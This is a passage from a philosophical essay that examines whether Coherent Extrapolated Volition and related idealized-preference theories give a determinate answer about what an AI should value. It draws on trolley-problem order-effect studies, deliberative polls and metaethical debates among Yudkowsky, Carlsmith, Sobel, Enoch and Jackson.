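The result is less reassuring if one group has 80 people and the other 20. The total for the smaller group is 100 − 160*h*, which is negative if more than 62.5% of the larger group hate it. Yudkowsky admits a similar danger, that a coherent 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He hopes that extrapolating people far enough would make them kinder. If so, the minority's fate could depend on how far the AI extrapolates.

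Most of Yudkowsky's reasons are about whether people would agree under one specification, not whether different specifications would give the same answer. In the earlier example of the television programme, people within each of the three societies agreed completely about the chimpanzees, but each society held a different opinion. Knowing more could likewise lead people to agree on an answer that depended on how they had learned the facts.

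Carlsmith suggests that partial agreement may be enough. He thinks few of his possible idealized selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible. Even if they disagreed about much else, he might reasonably prefer the world any of them would create to the one he would create without further reflection. Similarly, people who can't agree on a voting procedure may all reject one that would make everybody lose horribly.

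This is a good reason to expect some answers to hold under every serious specification. However, the answers most likely to hold may be those that people already give. Almost everyone opposes extinction without any extrapolation, for example. CEV is also meant to find present practices that later generations would condemn, and it is less clear that every serious specification would condemn the same ones.

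A commenter on Carlsmith's essay considers an argument for acting as if the procedures agree. If they do agree, people who stick to their present opinions miss out on a better answer. If they don't, no outcome is better than the others, so nobody loses by deferring to one of them. The commenter objects that people with firm convictions can lose something. Someone committed to protecting animals, for example, would give up something she cares about if she deferred to a procedure that happened to make her indifferent to them.

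### Trolley problems in two orders

Psychologists can test whether small differences in procedure change people's moral judgements. Many of their experiments use versions of the trolley problem. In one, called Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In another, called Push, somebody must push a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path to save the five. The *doctrine of double effect* treats these cases differently because it holds that using someone's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing it as a side effect.

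Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, presented cases of this kind in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The order had a similar effect on the judgements of all three groups. It also affected which principles the philosophers accepted afterwards. Of those who saw Switch first, 62% endorsed double effect, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first.

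Philosophers are a useful group to test because they have already done a lot of the thinking that an idealization would add. Some had dismissed earlier experiments, arguing that trained people would do better than the public. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on Daily Nous, discusses this reply as the "expertise defense".

In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) then looked for conditions that would reduce the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated Switch and either Push or a version in which a lever drops a person into the boxcar's path. The scale ran from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

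People who saw Switch first gave it an average rating of 3.2, while those who saw it second gave it 4.2. Since 4 means "neither good nor bad", the order moved the average from one side of neutral to the other. The difference was 0.62 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a medium-sized effect. When Switch came first, 24% of people gave Push and Switch the same rating, compared with 45% when Push came first. Philosophers showed order effects of about the same size as everyone else did.

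Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others. Reflection changed their answers, since 39% of them gave their two cases the same rating, compared with 54% of the others. But the researchers found no evidence that reflection reduced the effect of order.

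Expertise didn't seem to reduce the effect of order either. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26% rated their two cases the same when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

Wording also affected philosophers' choices. In one problem, a disease will kill 800 people unless somebody acts, and the choice is between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. In problems like this, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were worded in terms of lives saved, and 79% when they were worded in terms of deaths. Velleman's objection to full information relies on effects of this kind.

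These experiments fall far short of idealized reflection. Even the people told to reflect typically spent less than two minutes on a case, and nobody learned much or discussed the cases with others. In *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, Kauppinen defends the usual methods of ethics against such findings, partly by arguing that expertise with thought experiments depends on how people consider the scenarios. If he is right, answers to a short survey may be a poor guide to what the same philosophers would conclude after a long seminar.

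People who rated Switch first hadn't seen the other case yet, so the difference in ratings may partly reflect which cases they had considered, rather than the order in which they considered them. The question about double effect is a better test of path dependence, because everyone answered it after seeing both cases. The evidence from that question is mixed, because the later study didn't reproduce the original result. In the later study, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine when Switch came first, compared with 62% when it came second.

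An idealized person could also learn about these experiments and correct for the effects they found. Suppose a woman who rated Switch second learns that she would have rated it a point lower if she had seen it first. She may well agree that the order shouldn't matter, but that doesn't settle whether she should keep her rating, lower it by a point or choose something in between.

### Longer discussions

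Deliberative polls come somewhat closer to CEV's conditions. Organizers ask a random sample of people for their opinions, bring them together for a weekend or so to discuss balanced briefing material, and then ask again. Participants often change their minds, but comparing their opinions before and after one weekend doesn't show whether a different weekend would have changed them the same way.

Experimenters could test this by having 500 people spend a weekend reading and discussing written summaries about chimpanzees, while another 500 spend it visiting zoos and talking to keepers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that support for opening the cages starts at 50% in both groups, then rises to 60% among the readers and 75% among the visitors. The groups would then be 15 points apart, even though either result alone would look like progress towards an answer.

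The experimenters could then have the groups swap programmes for a second weekend. If both ended with similar levels of support, the order would have made little difference overall. If the gap remained, people would resemble the Fred who becomes a nurse or a mathematician depending on which year comes first. Even then, the experiment would cover only two weekends, and the organizers would have chosen the programmes.

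Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, doubt that people share a deeper goal that better understanding would reveal. They cite Yudkowsky's essay when describing the opposing view, that all disagreements result from misunderstanding and that everyone's better self would endorse one true objective. They think societies contain a lot of disagreement that "cannot be argued away", and stay together because they have ways of resolving conflicts.

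This claim is about actual societies, and people who can't settle a disagreement in a lifetime might settle it in a thousand years. It also doesn't show that the choice of specification matters. If idealized people split 60 to 40 under every specification, the AI would get the same result each time, even though the people still disagreed. The claim does weaken one reason for optimism, because if a society can work well without shared goals, its success isn't evidence that its members would turn out to share them.

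*Positive Alignment* mentions that studies of how well people's lives go in different countries find both universal patterns, such as the importance of social connection, and trade-offs that vary with context. An AI comparing specifications might find a similar mix, but these studies describe people's present lives, not what they would want on reflection.

### Which specifications belong in the table

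Before an AI can report that an answer holds under every reasonable specification, somebody has to decide which ones are reasonable. Each specification they include can reduce the number of questions on which all the specifications agree, but never increase it.

Suppose a programmer adds people who can refuse to hear any argument that threatens their deepest commitments, and only 40% of them would open the cages. The answer about the cages would then depend on the specification. If another programmer instead removed the people who favour simple principles and the people who grow up together, the two remaining specifications would agree about everything, including work. With only one row in the table, no disagreement would be possible, but the rows might agree on nothing if they included the potted plant and the man who cares only about eating bricks.

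A defender of the predictive reading can reply that the list of reasonable specifications matters much less for some questions. People with different lists might each find that every specification on their own list results in opposition to extinction. They would still have to judge that turning someone into a brick-eater isn't an improvement, but almost everyone shares that judgement. This seems right, and for such questions the choice among serious specifications wouldn't change the answer.

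But different specifications may disagree even about extinction. Philosophers have seriously proposed the kind of idealization that produces Sobel's informed self, who might think an ordinary person better off dead. The programmers could remove that idealization from the list. But if they removed it only because it gave the wrong answer about extinction, they would be using the answer to choose the specifications, and agreement among those that remained would not independently support the answer.

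### Searching for a specification that coheres

Yudkowsky limits how many definitions of what humanity "wants" the AI can try, and requires it to look for coherence without creating any. If every attempt fails, the AI should conclude that humanity can't be said to want anything in this sense, rather than replace the question with an easier one.

Searching through more definitions raises the chance that an unsuitable one will look coherent by accident. Suppose each unsuitable definition has a 10% chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9² = 19% with two such definitions and 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%, with sixteen. This is a reason to keep the search small, but it doesn't show which two definitions to try.

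Searching for coherence also doesn't test whether different specifications agree. Yudkowsky would let the AI try a second order of evaluation only if the first one failed. Suppose 71% of people would support freeing everyone from work under the first order, but 71% would oppose it under the second. If the AI counts 71% as coherent, it stops after the first order and never finds the opposite result, so the answer depends on which order the programmers chose to try first.

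The AI could run both extrapolations and compare the results, but then the programmers might pick the result they liked, which Yudkowsky's limits are meant to prevent. To avoid this, the AI could report only whether the results agree. The programmers would then learn whether their choice of conditions mattered, but not which choice would produce the result they prefer.

### Leaving options open

If the specifications disagree about work, the programmers could have the AI prevent extinction and let people decide about work themselves. This would extend Yudkowsky's rule of leaving options open to disagreements between specifications. He meant the rule for cases where the result is unpredictable even under a single specification.

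Yudkowsky also suggested that extrapolated people should need less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen. Our future selves' unexplained love of cheesecake might therefore justify stopping people from destroying existing cheesecakes, even if it didn't justify filling our lives with more. He later doubted that either this rule or the one requiring compromise belonged in the initial dynamic.

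These rules are cautious but not neutral. If the specifications disagree about the cages and the AI waits for people to decide, the chimpanzees stay caged, and many would die there during fifty years of discussion. The rule that favours preventing things over doing them doesn't settle whether to open the cages, because opening them could count as preventing harm or as making a change. Some options also disappear while people are deciding. Fred's aunt will die without him if he takes too long to choose between nursing and mathematics.

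Someone might defend waiting without taking sides between the specifications. Suppose one of two specifications is correct, each is equally likely to be the one, and acting on the correct one is worth 100 while acting on the other is worth −100. Acting now has an expected value of

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 0.

If waiting costs 10 and reveals which is correct, it is worth 100 − 10 = 90, so the AI should wait.

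This is a good argument if there is a correct specification and waiting would reveal it. But Yudkowsky thinks a grand unifying theory of what we should care about is unlikely, and that we will have to find the answer "the hard way, by making the decision". In that case, waiting leaves the decision to actual future people rather than to any of their extrapolated selves. We might well prefer this, but the calculation doesn't show that we should. How bad it is to wait also depends on how much a year in a cage matters, which is part of what people disagree about.

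Yudkowsky's own defence is partly a prediction. He guesses that people would want CEV to provide "emergency first aid" and leave humanity's other decisions to humanity. An AI could check this by adding a column to the table for whether people would want it to leave questions open when specifications disagree. If nearly everyone would want this under every serious specification, the rule would have the same support as preventing extinction. But people who give simple principles a lot of weight might want the cages opened today. The AI couldn't leave the rule itself open, because in the meantime it would have to either open the cages or keep them shut.

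## Whether a definition of value turns the choice into a fact

When the specifications disagree about the chimpanzees' cages, an AI with a complete table still has to act on one of them. But perhaps only one row could be the right one, because of what "right" means. Metaethics is the part of philosophy that studies what claims about value are about and what, if anything, makes them true. If the correct theory is that "right" refers to the result of one particular extrapolation, then the idealizing conditions are part of the word's meaning, and someone who proposed different conditions would be talking about something other than what is right.

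### Rightness as the output of a function

Yudkowsky holds a theory of this kind. CEV is his proposal about what to build, and Arbital's article on extrapolated volition describes the moral theory behind it. The article explains the theory with six apples on a table. No apple has "sixness" in it, and physicists don't need a sixness particle. There is still a fact about how many apples there are, because "count the apples" is a function that takes a description of the table and returns a number. Rightness would be the output of a much more complicated function that takes descriptions of possible worlds.

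This function starts from everything we value now, including the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, such as happiness, knowledge and friendship. It then accounts for arguments that might change the list. For a particular person at a particular moment, its output is what the article calls a logical constant. It has a definite value even if nobody has worked it out, like the thousandth prime number.

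The theory preserves much of how people ordinarily talk about morality. People can be wrong about what is right, since they can be wrong about the constant. They also can't make murder right by changing their own minds. If Fred took a pill that made him want to kill people, killing would still be wrong, because his present mind fixes the constant. A machine that maximizes paperclips doesn't disagree with Fred about what is right, because it isn't trying to compute his function. Arbital accepts that the theory gives up one common intuition, that a valid moral argument must be able to persuade anyone who understands it.

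The blog post *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) explains why a theory should allow for mistakes. If "wrong for me" just meant "I disapprove of it", nobody's moral attitudes could be mistaken, and there would be no point in reflecting on them.

On Yudkowsky's theory, an AI's forecast is evidence about morality. In Arbital's example, a trustworthy and very intelligent AI tells you that you wouldn't want to eat cows if you thought for a while. If "right" refers to what you would want after thinking, you have learned something about whether eating cows is right.

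How much you have learned depends on whether the AI used the right function. Say you begin with no idea whether eating cows is wrong, at 50%, and the AI's forecasts are correct 95% of the time. If you are certain that it extrapolated you in the way "right" requires, you should now be 95% confident that eating cows is wrong. If you are only 60% sure of that, and the forecast would otherwise be no evidence, your confidence should be

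0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

An AI that never made a mistake would raise this only to 0.80. The remaining doubt is about which function the word refers to.

### How a word could refer to such a function

Arbital lists the ideal-adviser theories of Railton and the economist John Harsanyi among the closest forerunners of this view. Another forerunner, Frank Jackson's moral functionalism, better explains how an ordinary word could refer to something so complicated.

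"Thermostat" refers to whatever switches the heating on when a room gets cold, and it doesn't matter whether the device contains a metal strip or a microchip. Jackson, a philosopher, treats moral words similarly. He starts with what people commonly accept about morality, for instance that it is usually wrong to break a promise, and that someone who thinks an act is right will tend to have some motivation to do it. Put all of this into one long statement, *T*, and replace each moral word with a variable. Then, roughly,

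right = the *x* for which *T*(*x*, …) is true.

Because people's current opinions about morality contradict each other, Jackson uses the opinions they would reach after debate and criticism, which he calls mature folk morality. This makes his theory resemble CEV, but it also means somebody has to say what maturing involves. In the earlier example, one society matured under the influence of a popular television programme and another gave everyone equal time to speak, and they formed different opinions about the chimpanzees. If both count as mature, there are two versions of *T*, and "right" may refer to a different property in each.

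### The open-question objection

Anyone who defines "good" has to answer an objection that the philosopher G. E. Moore made famous in 1903. If you know that Fred is a bachelor, you can't sensibly wonder whether he is married, but you can know what Fred's extrapolated self would want and still sensibly wonder whether that is good. According to the objection, "good" therefore can't mean "what the extrapolated self would want".

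The reply on Arbital is that two expressions can have the same meaning without this being obvious. Someone may have to think for a long time and consider many arguments before seeing that goodness and extrapolated volition are the same. In mathematics, for example, many people who understand decimals doubt that 0.999… (with the nines going on forever) equals 1, although this follows from what the symbols mean.

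This shows that an open question doesn't refute the definition, but it doesn't support any particular version of the definition. People who work through the mathematics end up agreeing about 0.999… without anyone first specifying how to idealize them. With "good", the defender predicts that the question would close after enough thought and argument. It might close for people who thought alone and gave simple theories a lot of weight, while people who grew up together might come to agree with Moore. To choose between these results, we would already have to know which group had thought about the question properly.

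The definition may also be more a proposal than a report of what people mean. Arbital says that human beings don't start out committed to any theory of metaethics. Their brains produce feelings that certain acts are right, and sometimes revise those feelings. The article describes its project as "rescuing" these confused ideas by finding the logical facts that fit them best. It compares this to discovering that warmth is disordered kinetic energy, which didn't make anything colder. But physicists could measure how well kinetic energy fitted what people had called warmth. A rescue of "right" also needs some test of fit, and several functions might pass it.

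### Counting a half-eaten apple

Suppose there are five whole apples and one half-eaten one on the table. Someone asked to count the apples might answer 5, 5.5 or 6. A shopkeeper, a cook and a parent clearing the table could each have good reason to prefer a different answer. A perfect predictor could find out how many English speakers would give each answer, but there may be no further fact about how many apples there "really" are. This rarely matters, because we can just say "whole apples".

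The same may be true of "right" when Fred's future depends on whether he nurses his aunt or studies mathematics first. Yudkowsky's theory is definite about *m*, Fred's present mind, but much less definite about *C*. One function extrapolates Fred with the nursing first, and another with the mathematics first. Each starts from the same present mind and has a definite output.

Both functions also have the features the theory was meant to preserve. Fred could be mistaken about the output of either. The pill would change neither of them, and neither would output an instruction to fill the world with paperclips. So these features don't show which function, if either, he means by "right".

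The pill case is easy because everyone agrees that the pill isn't an argument. The egoist novel is harder because the theory lets us say either that an altruist who reads it learns what was right all along or that the altruist comes to want something else. To choose between these descriptions, we would have to know whether the function includes the novel.

The theory also ties the constant to a particular moment. If she reads the novel on Monday night, programmers who model her on Monday morning and on Tuesday may get different constants. Each version of her can truthfully say that the other wants something different from what *she* calls right. An AI has to use one of the models, and it can't determine which one from what each version means by "right".

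If "right" is vague only in unusual cases, the definition would settle every question on which the serious candidates agree. But the AI could already act on those answers by comparing specifications, without any theory of what "right" means.

### Why charge the battery?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch challenges theories like these at an earlier point. He asks why anyone who thinks that our responses make things valuable should idealize those responses at all. His argument goes roughly like this:

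1. Before relying on a watch, it makes sense to charge the battery or clean the mechanism.
2. This makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. A neglected watch may show three o'clock when it is four.
3. If the watch's reading *made* it three o'clock, a neglected watch couldn't be wrong, and we would have no such reason to look after it.
4. On a response-dependent theory, our responses make things valuable. There is no independent value for them to track, so idealizing can't make them more accurate about it.
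5. Supporters of such theories therefore need a different reason to idealize. Without one, they should let people's actual responses count.

One of the other reasons Enoch considers, in Sobel's summary, is that idealized theories give better answers about what is good. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but says that many theories could be constructed to give the same answers, so a theory needs something else in its favour. Defending CEV this way would also mean choosing the extrapolation conditions by the answers they give.

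Another reason is that when people are unsure whether something would be good for them, they ordinarily try to imagine it more fully, and then trust their reactions more. Enoch replies that the best explanation for this is people's belief, true or false, that there are independent facts about value and that imagining something more fully helps them detect those facts more reliably.

Finally, someone could keep the practice but give up the belief. Enoch concedes that his argument doesn't defeat a theory that openly revises what people mean. Sobel thinks this is a large concession, because Brandt, Railton and others offered their theories as revisions of this kind. Yudkowsky's "rescue" is probably one too. But people can revise a word's meaning in more than one way, so this defence leaves open which revision an AI should use.

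### Sobel's perfect forecast

Sobel thinks Enoch overlooked a better reason to idealize. In one of his examples, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, but doesn't know that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be miserable. She wants the marriage she imagines, which she can't have. If she knew exactly what the real marriage would be like and still wanted it, her desire would be for the marriage she would actually get.

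He takes the idea from Sidgwick, who wrote of someone with "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what it would be like to get what they want. As with Enoch's watch, there is something independent to get right. But it is an ordinary fact about what the marriage would be like, and nobody has to assume that the marriage already has a value for the woman to detect.

Sobel also denies that actual desires are the natural starting point. Enoch argued that they are, because philosophers such as Railton want a person's good to be something that isn't alien to that person. Sobel answers that people don't usually feel alienated from their better-informed wishes. Visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and it would be strange not to ask because the resulting wish might not be one's own. People also reject some of their own actual desires, so giving authority to all of them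 would be a poor way to avoid alienation.

Enoch points out again, in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, that supporters of response-dependent theories rarely count all of our actual responses, and instead give some a special status. Sobel's argument seems stronger where someone has a false picture of an option. If my response to a thing makes it valuable, it would be odd to judge its value by my response to something else that I had mistaken for it.

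But this supports only part of CEV. Making Fred hate people less might help him if hatred gave him a false picture of Steve. If he already sees Steve accurately and hates him anyway, Sobel's argument gives no reason to change him. It also gives no reason for people to grow up together, except where doing so would help them see their options more clearly.

Sobel's version still appeals to anyone who thinks extrapolation is prediction, because it requires perfect forecasts of what people's options would be like, and an AI might be able to supply them. The difficulty, as with the sympathetic and obtuse lives, is that one person has to take them all in. Sobel accepts that an idealization that can't provide the perfect forecast loses this justification.

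Philosophers who favour idealizing also disagree about how much a theory needs. Sobel notes that Bernard Williams required only that people have no false beliefs, while David Lewis wanted them to imagine their options accurately but did not require them to know every truth. Dorsey argues that idealization is central to these theories, but not in the way most of their supporters think. If the idea that responses make things valuable implied one set of conditions, its supporters would probably agree more about them.

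### Two fabrics under different lamps

Another way to answer Enoch is to compare reasons with colours. On one view, a shirt is red if it looks red to people with normal eyesight in normal light. A white shirt may look red under a red lamp, so we take it to the window before deciding. We are then idealizing our response, even though on this view nothing is red independently of how it would look to anyone. Jurjako argues in *Normative reasons* that theories of reasons can answer Enoch in the same way, provided they can distinguish appearance from reality. He also defends such a theory in his book *Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* (2024).

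The analogy shows that it can make sense to improve the conditions without having an independent standard, but it helps less with choosing the conditions. Two pieces of fabric can match in daylight and look different under shop lamps. With enough measurements, a physicist could predict how they would look to anybody under any lamp, but those predictions wouldn't determine which lamp shows whether they *really* match. We usually say daylight, perhaps because people spent most of history judging colours by it. The table of malaria deaths and the week on the ward are like two lamps for Denny, but people have no custom of treating either as daylight.

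In *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, Jaffro criticizes the analogy with colour. When a responsible person judges that she ought to do something, she bases this judgement on many moral considerations, and this is not a response in the sense that seeing a colour is. If Jaffro is right, good conditions for moral judgement probably have to include weighing those considerations well. Defining "well" would require a moral standard, whereas we can describe good light for looking at shirts without saying what colour they ought to be.

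It is also unclear whether people mean anything like this by their moral words. Sun (2026), commenting on Jurjako's book in *Why Endorse Response-Dependent Theories?*, doubts that a revised meaning is worth having. Sun suggests that people need the concept of a moral reason because some things seem to matter regardless of what anyone wants. If nothing matters in that way, it isn't clear why we should revise the concept instead of giving it up.

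Jurjako also considers that no revision may be necessary. When researchers have asked non-philosophers about two people who disagree on a moral question, some have said that both can be correct. This might suggest that they already think morality depends on people's minds. Sun replies that they may only mean that an act can be acceptable in one situation and wrong in another, which is compatible with any theory.

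An AI could predict how these people would answer better questions and so settle what they meant by "right". If they turned out to mean something that no extrapolation could supply, programmers could still give the word a new meaning, but they would be choosing that meaning.

### If moral truth is independent of us

A moral realist, in the sense used here, thinks that some things are right or wrong regardless of anyone's actual or idealized responses. Realists can easily explain why we should idealize people's responses, because they treat the idealizing conditions as a way of detecting moral truth. On this view, the best conditions are the ones that detect it most reliably, so there is a correct answer about which conditions to choose.

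But a question can have a correct answer that prediction can't find. A perfect predictor could know that people would want the cages opened after one procedure and left shut after another, but it would have no independent standard for checking which answer was right. Sun notes that philosophers usually regard normative properties as having no causal effects. If that is correct, the predictor could trace every cause of every moral opinion without finding the moral facts, so it couldn't tell which opinions matched them.

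Realists could begin with cases that seem certain. They might reject any procedure that leads people to approve of torturing babies, then trust the remaining ones on harder questions. This is a sensible method if there is a moral truth to find. Scientists calibrated early thermometers in a similar way, by marking where the liquid stood in melting ice and in boiling water and dividing the distance between the marks into equal parts. But mercury and alcohol expand differently, so thermometers containing them could match at both marks and still give different readings in between. Two procedures could likewise give the same answer about torture and different answers about the cages, and a realist would need more moral knowledge to know which to trust.

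Some realists think that moral properties are natural ones with ordinary effects. Sun gives the example of a theory on which being morally wrong is the same as causing unnecessary harm. If that theory is true, an AI could investigate whether the cages harm chimpanzees unnecessarily without having to extrapolate anybody's volition. But forecasts of harm wouldn't show that the theory is true, because someone who thinks that wrongness consists in breaking fair agreements could accept them all.

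### If our concepts contain the conditions

The predictive reading is most likely to be right if someone like Jackson or Yudkowsky is correct and analysing our concepts would reveal the conditions. How people use words is a natural fact, so a perfect predictor would know how everyone would apply "right" to any case and which corrections they would accept. If these facts singled out one function, the programmers could find *C* by studying language, and the AI would have all the information it needed to identify the row that "right" referred to.

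If our usage fits several functions equally well, however, more predictions about usage won't help. As with the half-eaten apple, we could know every fact about the word and still have to decide how to use it.

Even a unique function might not end the dispute about what to build. Suppose English speakers' concept of "right" clearly excludes changes of mind that come from the novel. The altruist's brother, who has read it, could accept this as a point about English but still want the AI to do what is "right-plus", which is the output of the same function with the novel included. He and his sister could agree that his plan isn't right and that hers isn't right-plus, but they would still have to decide which function to give the AI.

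A defender of the definition can reply that this is no worse than arguing with a paperclip maximizer, which could also invent a word for whatever leads to the most paperclips, and that we don't abandon arithmetic because somebody prefers another operation to addition. That is fair, but most people aren't tempted to adopt the paperclip maximizer's word. The brother and sister, by contrast, share nearly all their concepts, and both functions extend something they used to have in common.

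### Choosing which idealized self to trust

Carlsmith ends his essay by questioning the authority of idealized selves. For a long time, his best guess about metaethics was that an idealized version of him determined what he should value. After considering how one process can be checked by another without end, he prefers to treat his idealized selves as possible advisers. He can find out what they would say, but he then has to decide how much to trust them.

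Carlsmith describes a friend who was upset by the thought that his own idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith replies that his friend doesn't have to accept this self's authority. The friend may have thought the conditions were ideal, but he can also respond to the fact that they would turn him into a Voldemort. Carlsmith would say the same if every idealizing procedure produced the same self. On his view, that convergence would be useful to know about, but people could still reject the result.

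Carlsmith explains this using the philosopher Ruth Chang's distinction between passive and active views of ethics. On a passive view, a person's true values already exist, even if only in a hypothetical version of that person, and each choice is an attempt to match them. Carlsmith thinks some choices have to create values instead. Clippy doesn't need to make such choices, because its goal is already built in. But people are still partly unformed, and he doubts that what they are now always determines what they should become.

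A perfect predictor might still forecast with certainty that the friend will reject the Voldemort, but it can't make the choice for him. Learning that he will reject the Voldemort doesn't give him a reason to do so, just as a judge can't justify a conviction by citing an infallible forecast that she will convict. The friend has to think about cruelty and whether he is willing to accept it in himself.

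The same freedom seems less appealing when the idealized self is the better person. If Harriet learned that an idealized version of her would have lost her sadism, she could decide that this version had become too soft. Carlsmith can say that she is mistaken if she has her facts wrong or defeats her own purposes, but perhaps not otherwise. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* objected to theories that treat people's moral attitudes as infallible, and Carlsmith grants that the choices he has in mind are infallible in a sense. He admits that he hasn't fully worked out how they differ from arbitrary choices. One difference he suggests is that the person making them isn't indifferent, as someone picking between two identical bales of hay would be.

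His friend is also choosing only for himself, whereas CEV's programmers would decide how an AI should treat everyone's idealized selves. An AI could leave more of that decision to individuals by showing them its forecasts and letting them decide which to trust, but it would still have to choose how to present galaxy Joe's opinions to someone who couldn't understand them.
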